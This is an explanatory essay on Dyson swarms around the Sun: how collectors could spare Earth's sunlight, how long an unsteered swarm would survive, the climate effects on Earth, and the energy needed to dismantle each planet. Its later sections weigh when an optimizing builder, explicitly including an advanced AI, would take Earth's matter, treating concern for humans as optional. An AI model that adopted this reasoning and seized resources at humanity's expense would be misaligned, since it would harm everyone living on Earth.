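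Careful timing could partly solve the problem of collectors blocking Earth's sunlight. At 0.397 AU, slightly beyond Mercury's average distance, a collector circles the Sun exactly four times a year, so it returns to the same place on the same date. If it misses the line between the Sun and Earth one year, it will miss it every year until other planets disturb its orbit. The builders could avoid using the roughly 3 percent of positions from which collectors would cross the line. But that would leave about 2,000 times as much of the sphere empty as a moving gap does, and every collector would have to orbit at the same distance. Circular orbits of the same size always cross, so the collectors would need precise timing to avoid hitting one another.

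### Turning aside, hovering, moving out or lighting Earth

A flat collector can open the gap without leaving its orbit. As it approaches the line between the Sun and Earth, it turns edge-on to Earth to let the light past, then turns back once it has crossed. At Mercury's distance, collectors orbit at about 48 kilometres per second and the gap moves at 11.5, so a collector takes about four hours on average to cross it. Collectors orbiting in Earth's plane would have to turn every 116 days, for up to six and a half hours each time. In an evenly spread swarm, the average collector would have to turn only about once every 30 years.

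The swarm loses very little power by turning its collectors, because only about 14 in a million are inside the gap at any moment. The turns must be accurate, since a collector one degree away from edge-on would cast 1.7 percent of its full shadow. Bulky engines and radiators would block some light whichever way they faced, so the method suits thin sheets best. Armstrong and Sandberg expect collectors to have large energy reserves for minor course corrections, and these reserves could also power the turns.

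Unlike orbiting collectors, statites hover, so they could stay north and south of the plane of Earth's orbit and leave a permanent band empty. The band would take up 0.74 percent of the sphere at Mercury's distance, and collectors beyond Earth's orbit could recover most of the light that passed through it. Lacki also describes "quasites", collectors that sunlight partly supports, so that they orbit more slowly than unsupported ones. If sunlight supported 94 percent of a collector's weight, the collector would take exactly a year to circle the Sun at Mercury's distance, and a gap between such collectors could keep pace with Earth. An absorbing sheet would have to weigh about 0.82 grams per square metre to do this, barely more than a statite.

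These lightweight designs depend on a precise balance with sunlight. Lacki lists things that would upset it, including sunspots, flares, a slight tilt of the sail and damage to its surface. The Sun is also slowly brightening, and he estimates that this alone would clear an untended statite swarm out of the solar system within about 100,000 years.

A swarm wholly outside Earth's orbit needs no gap to let sunlight reach Earth. Peters calculates that his partial silicon sphere at 2.13 AU would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin. The efficiency of solar cells depends strongly on their temperature, as Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* stresses, so a builder could choose a distant orbit to keep the cells cool, regardless of the effect on Earth. The drawback is that a complete sphere at 2.13 AU has 30 times the area of one at Mercury's distance, and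 even one at 1.1 AU has eight times as much.

The builders could also leave no gap in the swarm and light Earth with lamps or beams. Replacing all the sunlight that Earth intercepts would take 1.7 × 10^17 watts of light. If a third of the sunlight that the collectors caught became electricity and half of the electricity became light, this would use about 2.7 × 10^-9 of the Sun's output. A gap with collectors behind it would lose a sixth as much of the output, while a gap without them would lose far more. Supplying only the colours that plants use would roughly halve the output needed for artificial light. Any interruption to this light would leave Earth dark at once, whereas sunlight would keep arriving through a gap even if the power supply failed, at least until the collectors drifted.

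### Collisions in an untended swarm

All the methods that keep an inner swarm open to Earth need upkeep, and a dense swarm needs upkeep anyway to survive. Lacki calculates how long collectors would last if nobody steered them. For randomly arranged orbits, the average time before a collector hits another is roughly:

collision time ≈ orbital period / covering fraction

His fuller formula includes the swarm's thickness and the collectors' speeds, and usually gives a shorter time. For a complete, fully random swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun, it gives 0.16 years, or about two months.

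The swarm would break up much sooner than that, in about two days at Earth's distance, because each collision throws out fragments fast enough to destroy other collectors. In his simulations, fine debris first gouges craters in intact collectors, and some of the larger pieces knocked out can shatter others. At Mercury's distance, where collectors orbit faster, the same formulas give a collision time of two weeks and a breakup time of about six hours. *Dust to Dust* (2026), which builds on this work, also concludes that an abandoned dense swarm with random orbits would destroy itself immediately.

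The six-hour figure is less certain for very light collectors. Lacki assumes that they are about as strong as satellites, and his debris formulas are based largely on experiments with projectiles fired into solid targets. A collision might only puncture a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick. The collision times are more certain because they depend mainly on geometry.

Careful design would delay the collisions. Lacki's best arrangement is a stack of circular belts at slightly different distances from the Sun, each tilted a little more than the last, so that neighbours move in nearly the same direction. Without steering, other planets would still pull the belts out of line. Jupiter's gravity gradually stretches circular orbits tilted by more than about 39 degrees to its own and swings them towards its plane, where they cut across other belts at high speed. Lacki estimates that this would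 destroy a swarm at Earth's distance in a few hundred thousand years. His formula gives about 600,000 years for the same disturbance at Mercury's distance.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider collisions manageable, but they assume a working swarm that corrects its course, so their view is consistent with these results. Lacki finds that sunlight alone might provide enough thrust for such corrections. At Earth's distance from the Sun, even a heavy collector of one tonne per square metre could gain about 0.14 kilometres per second from sunlight in a thousand years, while the disturbances take tens of thousands of years to build up. Thin foil would gain far more speed. Collectors could also push off one another with tethers during near misses, and self-copying repair machines could recycle the wreckage, except for the finest dust, which sunlight would blow away.

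### What debris would do to the gap

Failed collectors would shade Earth well before a swarm collapsed, since they could no longer turn edge-on. A flat sheet tumbling at random blocks, on average, half as much light as it would face-on. If 1 percent of the collectors in a complete swarm failed and began tumbling, Earth would lose about 0.5 percent of its sunlight, five times the normal variation over the solar cycle. Keeping the gap clear would mean removing failed collectors from the whole swarm, because any of them might eventually drift across it.

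A full collapse would fill the gap with dust. Grinding a solid sheet into fine grains exposes the material inside it, so the same mass can block much more light. By Lacki's formula, grinding a complete swarm of Armstrong and Sandberg's half-millimetre iron sheets into grains a thousandth of a millimetre in radius would give an optical depth of about 375. A depth of 4.6 is enough to block 99 percent of the light. If the dust spread evenly, grinding up just 1 percent of that swarm would leave Earth with about 2 percent of its sunlight. The thin iron film, ground entirely into such dust, would still let about half the light through.

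Lacki expects the dust to clear in about one orbital period, or three months at Mercury's distance. The grains keep colliding until they are small enough for sunlight to push them out of the solar system. With the swarm gone, Earth would have full sunlight again.

Builders who wanted a swarm to last without constant steering might remove the planets that disturb it. Lacki raises this possibility and calculates that dismantling a planet like Earth would take only a few days of the Sun's energy output. By his formula, Earth is a little under half as disruptive as Jupiter to a swarm at Mercury's distance.

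## How a swarm would change Earth's temperature

A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave Earth dark, but the planet usually wouldn't freeze. Electricity that runs a machine ends up as heat, and the swarm has to radiate that heat or it will melt. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* finds that a long-lived swarm can't build up much energy, so whatever it collects has to leave again. Unless the energy leaves as a beam or becomes matter, Earth keeps receiving about as much power as it does now, but as infrared.

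Storing the energy would not delay this for long. Good batteries hold about a megajoule per kilogram. If builders turned all of Mercury into batteries, the Sun's output would fill them in 14 minutes.

### Earth's heat from a swarm at Mercury's distance

The swarm's temperature follows from setting the power it radiates equal to the Sun's output, as Amiri (2026), in *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram*, does for shells around smaller stars:

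L = 4πa²σT⁴

A swarm that surrounds the Sun at distance a warms to the temperature T at which its outer surface radiates the full solar output, L. Only the outer surface sends heat away, because heat from the inner surface lands on another part of the swarm. At Mercury's distance, each square metre has to radiate 9,090 watts, which requires a temperature of 633 kelvin. By the time this heat reaches Earth's orbit, it has spread over 6.7 times the area. Each square metre facing the swarm then receives 1,361 watts, the same as from sunlight today.

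Seen from Earth, the swarm would be a disc about 45 degrees wide, some 85 times as wide as the Sun. It would be cooler than the roughly 800 kelvin at which solid objects start to glow visibly, so people would feel its heat but it would look dark.

If an unfinished swarm's collectors are evenly spread, Earth still receives the same total power, because the swarm replaces the sunlight it blocks with an equal amount of infrared. A 10 percent loss of sunlight could freeze the planet if nothing replaced it, but with the infrared, the average temperature might change by only a degree or so before climate feedbacks.

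Mirrors change the mix of starlight and waste heat that escapes, but not the total power. Wright gives the example of a shell that absorbs a third of the starlight reaching it, lets a third through and reflects a third. The reflected light returns to the star, which heats up slightly and emits it again, so half of the star's power escapes as starlight and half as waste heat.

### Why infrared acts differently from sunlight

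Earth reflects about 30 percent of sunlight, mostly from clouds, ice and bright ground. The swarm's infrared would be strongest at a wavelength of about 4.6 microns, and even fresh snow absorbs nearly all infrared at such wavelengths. If Earth reflected only 5 percent of the swarm's infrared, it would absorb an average of 323 watts per square metre of its surface, compared with about 238 now.

Heat from the swarm would warm Earth, but the greenhouse effect would weaken. The greenhouse effect works because air lets most sunlight in and stops most of the infrared going out. Under a swarm, the air would also stop much of the incoming heat before it reached the ground. Dyson pointed out that air is transparent to infrared between 8 and 12 microns, but only about a fifth of the swarm's heat would fall in that range. About another tenth would fall in a narrower gap near 4 microns, and the air would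 absorb most of the remaining 70 percent.

A simple model that treats the atmosphere as a single layer shows how the two effects compare:

σT⁴ = F × (2 − p) / (2 − q)

T is the temperature of the ground and F is the heat that Earth absorbs per square metre. The air absorbs a share p of F and a share q of the heat rising from the ground. Today F is 238 watts per square metre and p is about a third, so setting q to 0.98 gives the actual average temperature of 288 kelvin (15 degrees Celsius).

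With F at 323 and p at 0.7, the ground would settle at 292 kelvin, slightly warmer than now. If the air blocked incoming heat as effectively as it blocks outgoing heat, the greenhouse effect would vanish and the ground would settle at 275 kelvin, just above freezing. The model is crude, but in both cases it puts Earth within about 15 kelvin of its present temperature.

Plants would die anyway, because photosynthesis needs light with wavelengths shorter than about 0.7 microns. Radiation from a swarm at 633 kelvin would peak at about 4.6 microns, where a photon carries only about a seventh of the energy of a photon of red light, and a plant can't compensate by absorbing more of these weaker photons. Only about 5 × 10^-11 of the swarm's radiation would have a short enough wavelength, leaving plants with nearly ten billion times less usable light than they get today.

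Even a swarm at 1,500 kelvin, hot enough to melt copper, would give plants only about 0.15 percent of the usable light they get today, and shade plants need about 1 percent. Animals that depend on plants would starve long before they ran short of oxygen, because the decay of every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1 percent of the oxygen in the air.

### When Earth would freeze

The usual mistake is to treat energy converted to electricity as if it had disappeared. In one online discussion of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a participant reasoned that collectors that were one-third efficient would re-radiate only two-thirds of the Sun's energy, and guessed that Earth would average −60 degrees Celsius. Someone who replied imagined more shells around the first, each using a third of the heat that reached it, so that the heat escaping would fall to 44 percent of the Sun's output,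 then 30, then 20.

The next comment in the discussion corrected this, since each shell would radiate all the energy it captured, but at a lower temperature. The correction holds for computers, factories and anything else that turns its power into heat. The one-third efficiency affects Earth's temperature only if the electricity goes elsewhere.

If the builders sent that third out of the solar system, Earth's average temperature would be between −25 and −9 degrees Celsius in the one-layer model. Most of the oceans would freeze over. Lasers, radio beams and fast spacecraft could all carry the energy away.

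Wright calculates that a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun could at best turn 97 percent of the starlight into beams or new matter, with its radiators at 160 kelvin. At Mercury's distance, the same formulas give a maximum of 95 percent and a radiator temperature of about 300 kelvin. In that second case, Earth would receive about 70 watts per square metre and cool to about 133 kelvin (−140 degrees Celsius). Oxygen and nitrogen would still be gases at that temperature.

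Turning the energy a swarm collects into antimatter is one of the few ways to store it for long. The Sun's output each second is equivalent to 4.3 million tonnes of matter. Moving large masses against gravity also stores energy. Taking Mercury apart would use too little energy to make a difference to Earth, but taking Jupiter apart would absorb the Sun's full output for about 170 years. Wright notes that the Sun would need about 30 million years to produce enough energy to pull itself apart, so star lifting, the removal of matter from a star, could absorb its output for far longer.

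Earth could also freeze if the swarm radiated its heat in other directions. A belt at Mercury's distance, exactly in the plane of Earth's orbit, could hide the Sun all year while covering only 0.7 percent of a sphere around the Sun at that distance. It would absorb 0.7 percent of the Sun's output and radiate that heat widely, so Earth would receive about 1 percent of its present power. This thin belt could therefore chill Earth far more than a complete swarm. Builders could have a similar effect with a complete swarm by angling its radiators away from the planets' orbits.

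### How fast the air and oceans would cool

If Earth suddenly received no heat, it would at first keep losing about 240 watts per square metre. That is enough to cool the air by 2 kelvin a day if nothing else warmed it. Land far from the sea would fall below freezing within a week or two, while heat from the water would keep coasts milder for longer.

The oceans would at first cool by only about 0.7 kelvin a year. Seawater becomes denser as it cools, so cold water at the surface sinks and warmer water replaces it. Most of the ocean would have to approach freezing before ice could cover it. The water now averages about 4 degrees Celsius and freezes near −2, so cooling it that far would take about eight years at the initial rate, and longer because a colder planet loses heat more slowly.

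In *Present-day and ice-covered equilibrium states in a comprehensive climate model*, Marotzke and Botzet (2007) cut sunlight to nearly zero, and ice covered their simulated Earth completely within 15 years. In *Climate and ocean circulation changes toward a modern snowball Earth*, a sudden cut to 94 percent of present sunlight took much longer, about 1,300 years, to freeze the simulated planet over.

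Once ice covered the sea, it would insulate the water below. With the surface at 133 kelvin, an ocean of average depth would take more than 100,000 years to freeze to the bottom.

In Marotzke and Botzet's model, the ice stayed when normal sunlight returned. It also survived ten times today's carbon dioxide, but a hundred times broke it up. The ice survives because it reflects so much sunlight. It would absorb nearly all of a swarm's infrared, so a swarm that stopped sending its power away could probably thaw Earth even though normal sunlight could not.

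### A swarm outside Earth's orbit

If the collectors were beyond Earth's orbit, Earth would keep its sunlight but could overheat, because the swarm's inner side would radiate heat towards it from every direction, day and night.

For a complete black shell at R times Earth's distance from the Sun, this heat comes to S/R² for every square metre of Earth's surface, where S is 1,361 watts. Sunlight averages S/4 over the whole surface. If Earth were also black and had no atmosphere, its temperature would be:

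T = 278 × (1 + 4/R²)^(1/4) kelvin

At 2.13 times Earth's distance, the shell would be at 270 kelvin. It would add 300 watts per square metre to the 340 from the Sun and warm Earth by about 48 kelvin. The formula gives these results for other distances:

| Distance of complete shell from the Sun | Temperature of shell | Warming of a black Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 AU, just outside Earth's orbit | 394 K | 138 K |
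| 1.1 AU | 375 K | 123 K |
| 2.13 AU | 270 K | 48 K |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter) | 173 K | 10 K |
| 9.6 AU (Saturn) | 127 K | 3 K |

A complete shell would have to be about as far from the Sun as Saturn to limit its direct warming of Earth to 3 kelvin. Even if it were made of foil weighing 50 grams per square metre, it would have four times the mass of Mercury.

Earth reflects some sunlight but almost none of the shell's infrared. With the shell at 2.13 AU, Earth would have to radiate about 540 watts per square metre, nearly twice the 280 to 290 that a planet with oceans can normally radiate. If that limit still applied under such a warm sky, the oceans would start to evaporate.

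Coating the inside of a complete shell with a material that radiates poorly would not keep the interior cooler, because the material would also absorb poorly. Heat would reflect around inside until it built up to the same level. Builders would have to leave gaps in the shell or pump the heat to its outer side.

Whatever happens to Earth, a swarm's builders would have some reason not to place it outside Earth's orbit. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* concludes that the best use of matter is generally a very small, hot sphere, and that nesting several shells brings little or no benefit. By its formula for ideal computers, moving a swarm from Mercury's distance to 2.13 AU would allow 2.5 times as much computing but require 30 times the area. Builders short of matter would therefore be more likely to darken Earth than to overheat it.

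### Peters's results

Peters reaches similar results for a sphere of solar panels. He told pv magazine that his method is a detailed balance of incoming and outgoing radiation, using textbook equations, and that all the relevant questions can be answered from conservation of energy. His panels are grey bodies, which absorb only part of the radiation that reaches them, and a black layer on the outside helps them shed heat. For panels at Earth's distance from the Sun, he assumes a temperature of about 400 kelvin and finds a maximum efficiency of 25 percent with a semiconductor that responds to photons above about 1.3 electronvolts.

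News reports say a complete swarm would warm Earth by 140 kelvin, but they disagree about where the swarm would be. Universe Today puts it outside Earth's orbit, Business Today's *Kardashev’s Curse?* puts it near the orbit, and Project Dyson's *New Scientific Research Shapes Our Dyson Swarm Strategy* (2026) puts it inside. The abstract of Peters's paper gives neither the 140-kelvin figure nor a swarm distance that corresponds to it.

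The energy balance best matches a shell just outside Earth's orbit. The formula above gives 138 kelvin of warming for a shell at 1 AU, and accounting for the sunlight Earth reflects moves the best match to about 1.1 AU. A shell at 2.13 AU would cause far less warming, and one inside Earth's orbit would not increase the power reaching Earth.

Peters's partial sphere at 2.13 AU would warm Earth by less than 3 kelvin. Its panels would cover 22 percent of the sphere, so they would intercept about 22 percent of the Sun's light. They would generate electricity equal to 4 percent of the Sun's output.

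A rough check gives about 6 kelvin of warming if both sides of the panels are black and the electricity is used far from Earth. If the inner side radiates only 30 percent as well as a black surface, the warming falls to about 3 kelvin. This reduction is possible with a partial sphere because heat can escape through the gaps. Peters's combination of grey panels and a black outer layer would have a similar effect, so his figure is plausible.

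This warming estimate may still be too low for the real Earth, because conservation of energy gives only the direct warming, which climate feedbacks could roughly triple. Peters says the partial sphere would require a system for controlling Earth's temperature.

### How a real atmosphere might respond

How air and clouds would behave under infrared is the least certain part of all these estimates. Marotzke and Botzet simulated the loss of sunlight with nothing to replace it, and the one-layer model has no weather. Sunlight now heats the ground, which warms the air above, and that air rises and forms clouds and rain. Infrared from a swarm inside Earth's orbit would heat the upper air more directly. Warm air above cooler air tends to stay where it is, so there could be much less rain, and the ground could end up colder than the upper air.

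Earth would lose visible light and also ultraviolet, which creates the ozone layer and, through the ozone, heats the stratosphere. Without ultraviolet, the ozone would gradually break down, while carbon dioxide and water vapour high in the air would absorb the swarm's infrared. The balance between these changes would affect how much water vapour reached the upper atmosphere and how much heat it trapped.

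The closest natural comparison to an Earth heated by a swarm is a planet orbiting a red dwarf, a small, cool star that gives off most of its light as infrared. But Amiri puts even the coolest red dwarfs at about 2,400 kelvin, nearly four times the temperature of a swarm at Mercury's distance. Their light is strongest near 1 micron, and air absorbs it much less than it would absorb the swarm's heat.

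## When Earth's own matter would be worth taking

A builder with a finished swarm might still want rock for computers, radiators or memory, even though it would not need Earth's rock to catch more sunlight. Whether it took Earth's rock would depend on how much it gained from extra matter and how much of that matter it could get more easily elsewhere.

### The cost of lifting matter off each body

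Lifting a kilogram from a body's surface and out of its gravity takes at least GM/R, the formula that gave 9 megajoules for Mercury. The table applies this formula to the rest of the solar system, using standard masses and radii. The last column shows how long the Sun takes to emit each body's binding energy. It uses Wright's estimate for the Sun and assumes uniform density for the other bodies.

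| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Energy to escape (megajoules per kilogram) | Solar output needed to take it all apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid belt | 0.0004 | 0.13 from Ceres, less from the others | under a second |
| Moon | 0.012 | 2.8 | 5 minutes |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 9 | 1.3 hours |
| Mars | 0.11 | 13 | 3.5 hours |
| Venus | 0.82 | 54 | 5 days |
| Earth | 1 | 63 | 7 days |
| Uranus | 14.5 | 230 | 1 year |
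| Neptune | 17 | 280 | 1.4 years |
| Saturn | 95 | 650 | 18 years |
| Jupiter | 318 | 1,800 | 170 years |
| Sun | 333,000 | 190,000 | 30 million years |

Earth's binding energy is 2.2 × 10^32 joules if its density is treated as uniform and about 2.5 × 10^32 if its dense core is included. Either figure is roughly a week of the Sun's output. A builder that always took the matter requiring the least energy per kilogram would reach Earth just after Venus. Earth requires only 17 percent more energy per kilogram than Venus, so a modest practical advantage could reverse their order.

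The large moons of the giant planets have weak gravity, but matter taken from them must also escape the planet. Matter from Ganymede, Jupiter's largest moon, needs about 4 megajoules per kilogram to escape the moon and another 59 to escape Jupiter, for a total of 63, the same as for Earth. Swinging past other moons could save some of this energy. Matter from Saturn's moon Titan needs only about 19 megajoules per kilogram, but both moons are roughly half ice.

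Robert Bradbury, whose unpublished analysis underlies Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury, estimated how long each stage would take in a message quoted by Leitl (1999) in *SPACE*. Dismantling Mercury and capturing the Sun's full output would take about 11 days. With that power, taking apart everything else except Saturn and Jupiter would take another 12 years, Saturn about 60 and Jupiter about 600. These times are three to five times the minimum in the table, so they allow for some waste. Uranus and Neptune would take up nearly all of the 12 years, and Earth about a month.

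### Why a week of sunlight is not a week of work

Bradbury's times assume that a planet can absorb and use the Sun's full power. Leitl objected that Mercury's surface was already almost too hot for machines. The waste heat from dismantling a planet has to leave through its surface, which limits how fast the work can go. Earth's binding energy is about 125 times Mercury's, but its surface area is only 6.8 times as large, so at the same temperature and efficiency Earth would take about 18 times as long to dismantle.

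Dismantling Earth would take about 410,000 years if its surface were kept at 1,000 kelvin and half the energy used became heat, compared with 22,000 years for Mercury. At 4,000 kelvin, Earth would take about 1,600 years. At 1,000 kelvin with only 1 percent of the energy lost as heat, it would take about 4,100 years.

Bradbury (1999), in *Planetary Dismantlement*, answered the objection by proposing radiators on tall, diamond-like towers that would grow as the heat increased. He also suggested boiling the planet and letting the vapour condense on thin surfaces far enough away to cool it. Towers suit Mercury because it has weak gravity and no air. Earth has stronger gravity and an atmosphere, and its oceans would turn to steam, which would trap heat until the builders removed it.

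Earth would take longer to dismantle than Mercury mostly because it has more mass. Each kilogram from Earth would take seven times the energy to lift, but the heat limit allows builders to lift about the same number of kilograms a second from either planet because their densities are similar.

### Earth's share of the supply

Earth has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so a builder that could use only rocky planets would roughly double its supply by taking Earth. But Earth makes up only 0.2 percent of the mass of all the planets. Most of the rest is hydrogen and helium, though the giant planets probably also contain several tens of Earth masses of heavier elements.

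The Sun contains about 4,500 to 6,000 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium, which make up 1.3 to 1.8 percent of its mass. They are mixed into the gas, so a builder would have to lift some 55 to 75 kilograms of the Sun to get one kilogram of them. Lifting each kilogram takes 190,000 megajoules, so getting heavy elements from the Sun would take around 200,000 times as much energy as getting the same mass of matter from Earth.

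### How much an energy-limited optimizer gains from rock

Suppose an optimizer wants to compute as much as possible and already collects all the Sun's light. Bradbury thought that Mercury or the Moon alone had enough mass to build cubic-centimetre computers that would use all that power, though he had not settled whether either had the right mix of elements. He thought the radiators would need far more matter than the computers. Halving a radiator's temperature means it needs 16 times the area to shed the same heat.

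Cooler radiators are useful because erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* uses it to find the greatest number of bit operations per second, r, that a complete sphere could perform:

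r = (4/3) × L / (kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T☉)

L is the Sun's output and T☉ is its surface temperature. At Mercury's distance, r is about 7.5 × 10^46. For a large, cool sphere, r grows as the fourth root of the mass, so doubling the mass raises r by only about 20 percent. In the paper's models, a builder that already uses about 10 percent of the starlight gains very little from each extra gram.

Adding Earth to Mercury, Venus, Mars and the Moon would double the supply of matter for radiators. At one kilogram of radiator per square metre, the figure Bradbury assumed, the other four bodies could surround the Sun with a sphere at about 4.6 AU, which would be at 184 kelvin. With Earth's matter, the sphere could extend to 6.5 AU and cool to 155 kelvin. At that lower temperature, ideal computers could do 19 percent more computation.

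Other uses of power would gain much less from cooler radiators. Engines working at the theoretical limit would turn 97.3 percent of the sunlight into useful work instead of 96.8 percent. Computers like today's, which use at least thousands of times more energy than the Landauer limit, would also gain little.

An energy-limited optimizer is restricted by power and gains little from more rock, but it may still have a reason to take Earth. Lifting Earth's matter and spreading it over the wider sphere would take about three months of solar output at perfect efficiency, mostly to move it away from the Sun. The resulting 19 percent increase in computing would make up for that energy in less than two years. By definition, an optimizer doesn't pass up a gain because it is small. It would leave Earth alone only if it saw a drawback to taking it or a better use for the same effort.

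### Matrioshka brains

The best-known design for a computer on this scale is the Matrioshka brain, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Matrioshka Brains* (Bradbury, 1999) describes it as a giant computer made of microelectronic or smaller components, usually built as shells around a star. The innermost shell would run on starlight, and each outer shell would run on waste heat from the one inside it.

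According to *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a single shell of computers might use about 30 percent of the star's power, but several nested shells might use 80 to 90 percent. Nesting would also suit the materials available, because builders could use heat-resistant compounds near the star and ordinary silicon farther out. *Reversible computing & MBrains* places each shell as close to the star as it can be without melting, and lists titanium carbide, aluminium oxide, diamond and silicon among the possible materials. However, each cooler shell needs much more radiator area.

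Nesting Dyson shells gains nothing if their computers are ideal. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, an inner shell working at the Landauer limit only performs calculations that the outer shell could have performed with the same energy. Any inefficiency in converting the light makes two shells worse than one. If the computers use far more energy than the limit, nested shells can do more computing than a single shell, because each can run a full set of machines on the same energy before passing it outwards as heat.

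The paper works through an example of this second case with five shells. The total work comes to more than the Sun's output because the shells use the same energy in turn. The masses below assume, as before, one kilogram per square metre:

| Temperature of shell | Distance from the Sun | Mass of shell (Earth = 1) | Work done by this shell and those inside it (solar output = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
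| 1,000 K | 0.16 AU | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| 100 K | 16 AU | 11 | 2.2 |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 1,400 | 2.9 |
| 10 K | 1,600 AU | 110,000 | 3.6 |

Mercury, Mars and the Moon have enough mass for the first two shells. The third would need more than five times the mass of all the rocky planets, and the last would need a third of the Sun's mass. If a builder made the first two shells and put all the remaining rocky matter into a third, including Earth would let that shell run at 157 kelvin instead of 191. In the ideal case, this would raise the total work by about 6 percent.

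So Earth's matter would be of only modest use in building even a Matrioshka brain. Earth has far too little matter for the cold outer shells, and the warm inner shells could be built without it.

### Optimizers limited by matter

For some uses of matter, capacity grows in direct proportion to mass. Memory is the clearest case, because each stored bit takes some number of atoms but may need almost no power while nobody reads or changes it. An optimizer that wanted to store as much as possible would double its capacity by doubling its matter. Living space and heavy shielding scale similarly. A solid shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance from the Sun would take roughly Earth's mass, according to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*.

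In a mailing-list message of April 2000, Bradbury made the same distinction between energy and matter. "Mercury has got to go," he wrote, because it had strong sunlight and a convenient position, but he doubted that collecting power would require dismantling much more. He thought computronium, matter arranged to compute as well as possible, was a different case. When another member of the list wanted to keep the planets for a while, Bradbury asked for a rational argument for leaving their material unused at the bottom of a gravity well.

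Fuel is a weaker reason to take Earth. Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release about 1.5 × 10^31 joules, 6 percent of the energy needed to pull Earth apart. Jupiter has millions of times as much hydrogen as Earth's oceans. Earth would be a valuable fuel only to a builder that could turn any matter entirely into energy. Converting all of Earth's mass would release as much energy as the Sun emits in 44 million years, about two billion times the energy needed to pull the planet apart.

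If an optimizer limited by matter took the easiest bodies to dismantle first, it would start with the asteroids, the Moon, Mercury and Mars. Together they have less than a fifth of Earth's mass, so it would soon move on to Venus and Earth.

### Reasons to take Earth early

That order makes most sense while energy is scarce. Once the swarm is complete, lifting a planet's worth of matter from Earth instead of Venus would take less than one extra day of the Sun's output. Heat would then be a bigger constraint than energy. Each planet loses heat through its own surface, so builders could dismantle all the rocky planets at once without slowing work on any of them. Because Earth would take the longest, an optimizer that wanted all the matter as soon as possible would start on Earth immediately instead of dismantling Venus first.

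Industry also starts on Earth, so the crust is its nearest ore. If mining grew in step with energy use, people would lose the surface they live on long before anyone dismantled the planet. People now extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of material a year. By the time waste heat was enough to start destroying the oceans, mines would remove the equivalent of 25 centimetres of rock from all the land on Earth every year. At the 400-kelvin limit for machines, they would remove more than seven metres a year.

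Lifting a million tonnes of factory equipment off Earth takes at least 6 × 10^16 joules, about as much energy as humanity uses in an hour. That much equipment might be enough to start an industry on the Moon or Mercury. Lifting a complete foil swarm takes about two trillion times as much energy. If launching used 2 × 10^16 watts, half of it became heat and the builders refined the material first, the job would take about 400,000 years. To go faster, they would have to accept the loss of the oceans. Even builders who did not care about the oceans would probably export machines from Earth and make the swarm elsewhere.

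Earth's air and water contain hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon, which are useful for plastics, coolants and diamond-like materials. Mercury has very little hydrogen or nitrogen. An industry already on Earth could take what it needed from the air and sea without digging, but there is more of these elements elsewhere. Venus's atmosphere contains about 230,000 times as much carbon as all living things on Earth, and Bradbury suggested using it. Ganymede probably has dozens of times as much water as Earth's oceans. Ceres has less water than Earth, but lifting it into space would take only a five-hundredth of the energy per kilogram.

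Taylor (2025) offers another argument for taking Earth early. *On Eating the Sun* suggests that consuming Earth would probably give a very advanced AI more than enough computing power to work out how to consume the Sun. But Earth isn't necessary for this. A swarm made from Mercury would provide vast computing power much sooner than a dismantled Earth, unless the builders found a way around the heat limit.

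### Reasons to leave Earth until later

Earth's deep gravity well protects it mainly while the swarm is growing, when energy spent lifting matter slows the building of more collectors. A builder at that stage would do better to mine Mercury, where lifting matter takes less energy. Earth becomes less protected once the swarm supplies plenty of power, because the energy needed to lift its matter is then less of a constraint.

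The planet's scientific value could last longer. Earth has the only known life, and an AI curious about how life or intelligence arises could not learn anything similar from Venus. Bradbury thought builders could keep much of this value by sampling planets in fine molecular detail as they took them apart. He recalled a proposal to do this to the top 10 to 50 metres of Earth to reconstruct the history of past cultures. He worried about where to put the data, because storing it takes matter that could otherwise be used for computers.

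Storing a detailed record of Earth's surface seems to require little matter. The top 50 metres of all the land makes up about three millionths of Earth's mass. If memory used a hundred atoms to describe each atom in that layer, the record would take about 0.03 percent of Earth's mass. Recording the whole planet in the same detail would take a hundred Earths, but a builder would have little reason to describe the mantle atom by atom.

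A record cannot fully replace a living planet, however. It would preserve the state of a forest on one day, but the optimizer could only simulate what the forest would have done next, and the simulation might be wrong. If the optimizer cares about such knowledge, it has a scientific reason to wait, possibly for a long time, but only until it has learned what it wants to know. Any concern it had for the people living on Earth would be a separate reason.

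Competing agents would take Earth's matter sooner. Taylor distinguishes a coordinated regime, in which the agents in charge act as one, from an uncoordinated one, in which several compete. Coordinated agents might avoid decisions that are hard to reverse. In the uncoordinated regime, whichever agent turned matter into machines fastest would gain an advantage, and an agent that spared Earth to study it might lose it to a rival.

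Taylor still expects the coordinated regime to consume the Sun, because the regime could later turn the resulting machines into other machines. That reasoning works for hydrogen, which is the same wherever it comes from, but poorly for a biosphere, which nobody could rebuild without an extremely complete record. A regime that avoided irreversible steps would therefore have more reason to hesitate over Earth than over the Sun.

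### The Sun as the main prize

Taylor argues that the planets are relatively unimportant, because the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. The argument rests on the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation of the fastest computer that physics allows for one kilogram of matter in one litre. The computer's maximum speed is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. If it works reversibly, without erasing information, it need not use up that energy as it runs. On this view, an AI needs energy much more as material for computers than as power to run them. Every optimizer is then limited by how much matter it has, and can use the Sun's hydrogen as well as a planet's rock.

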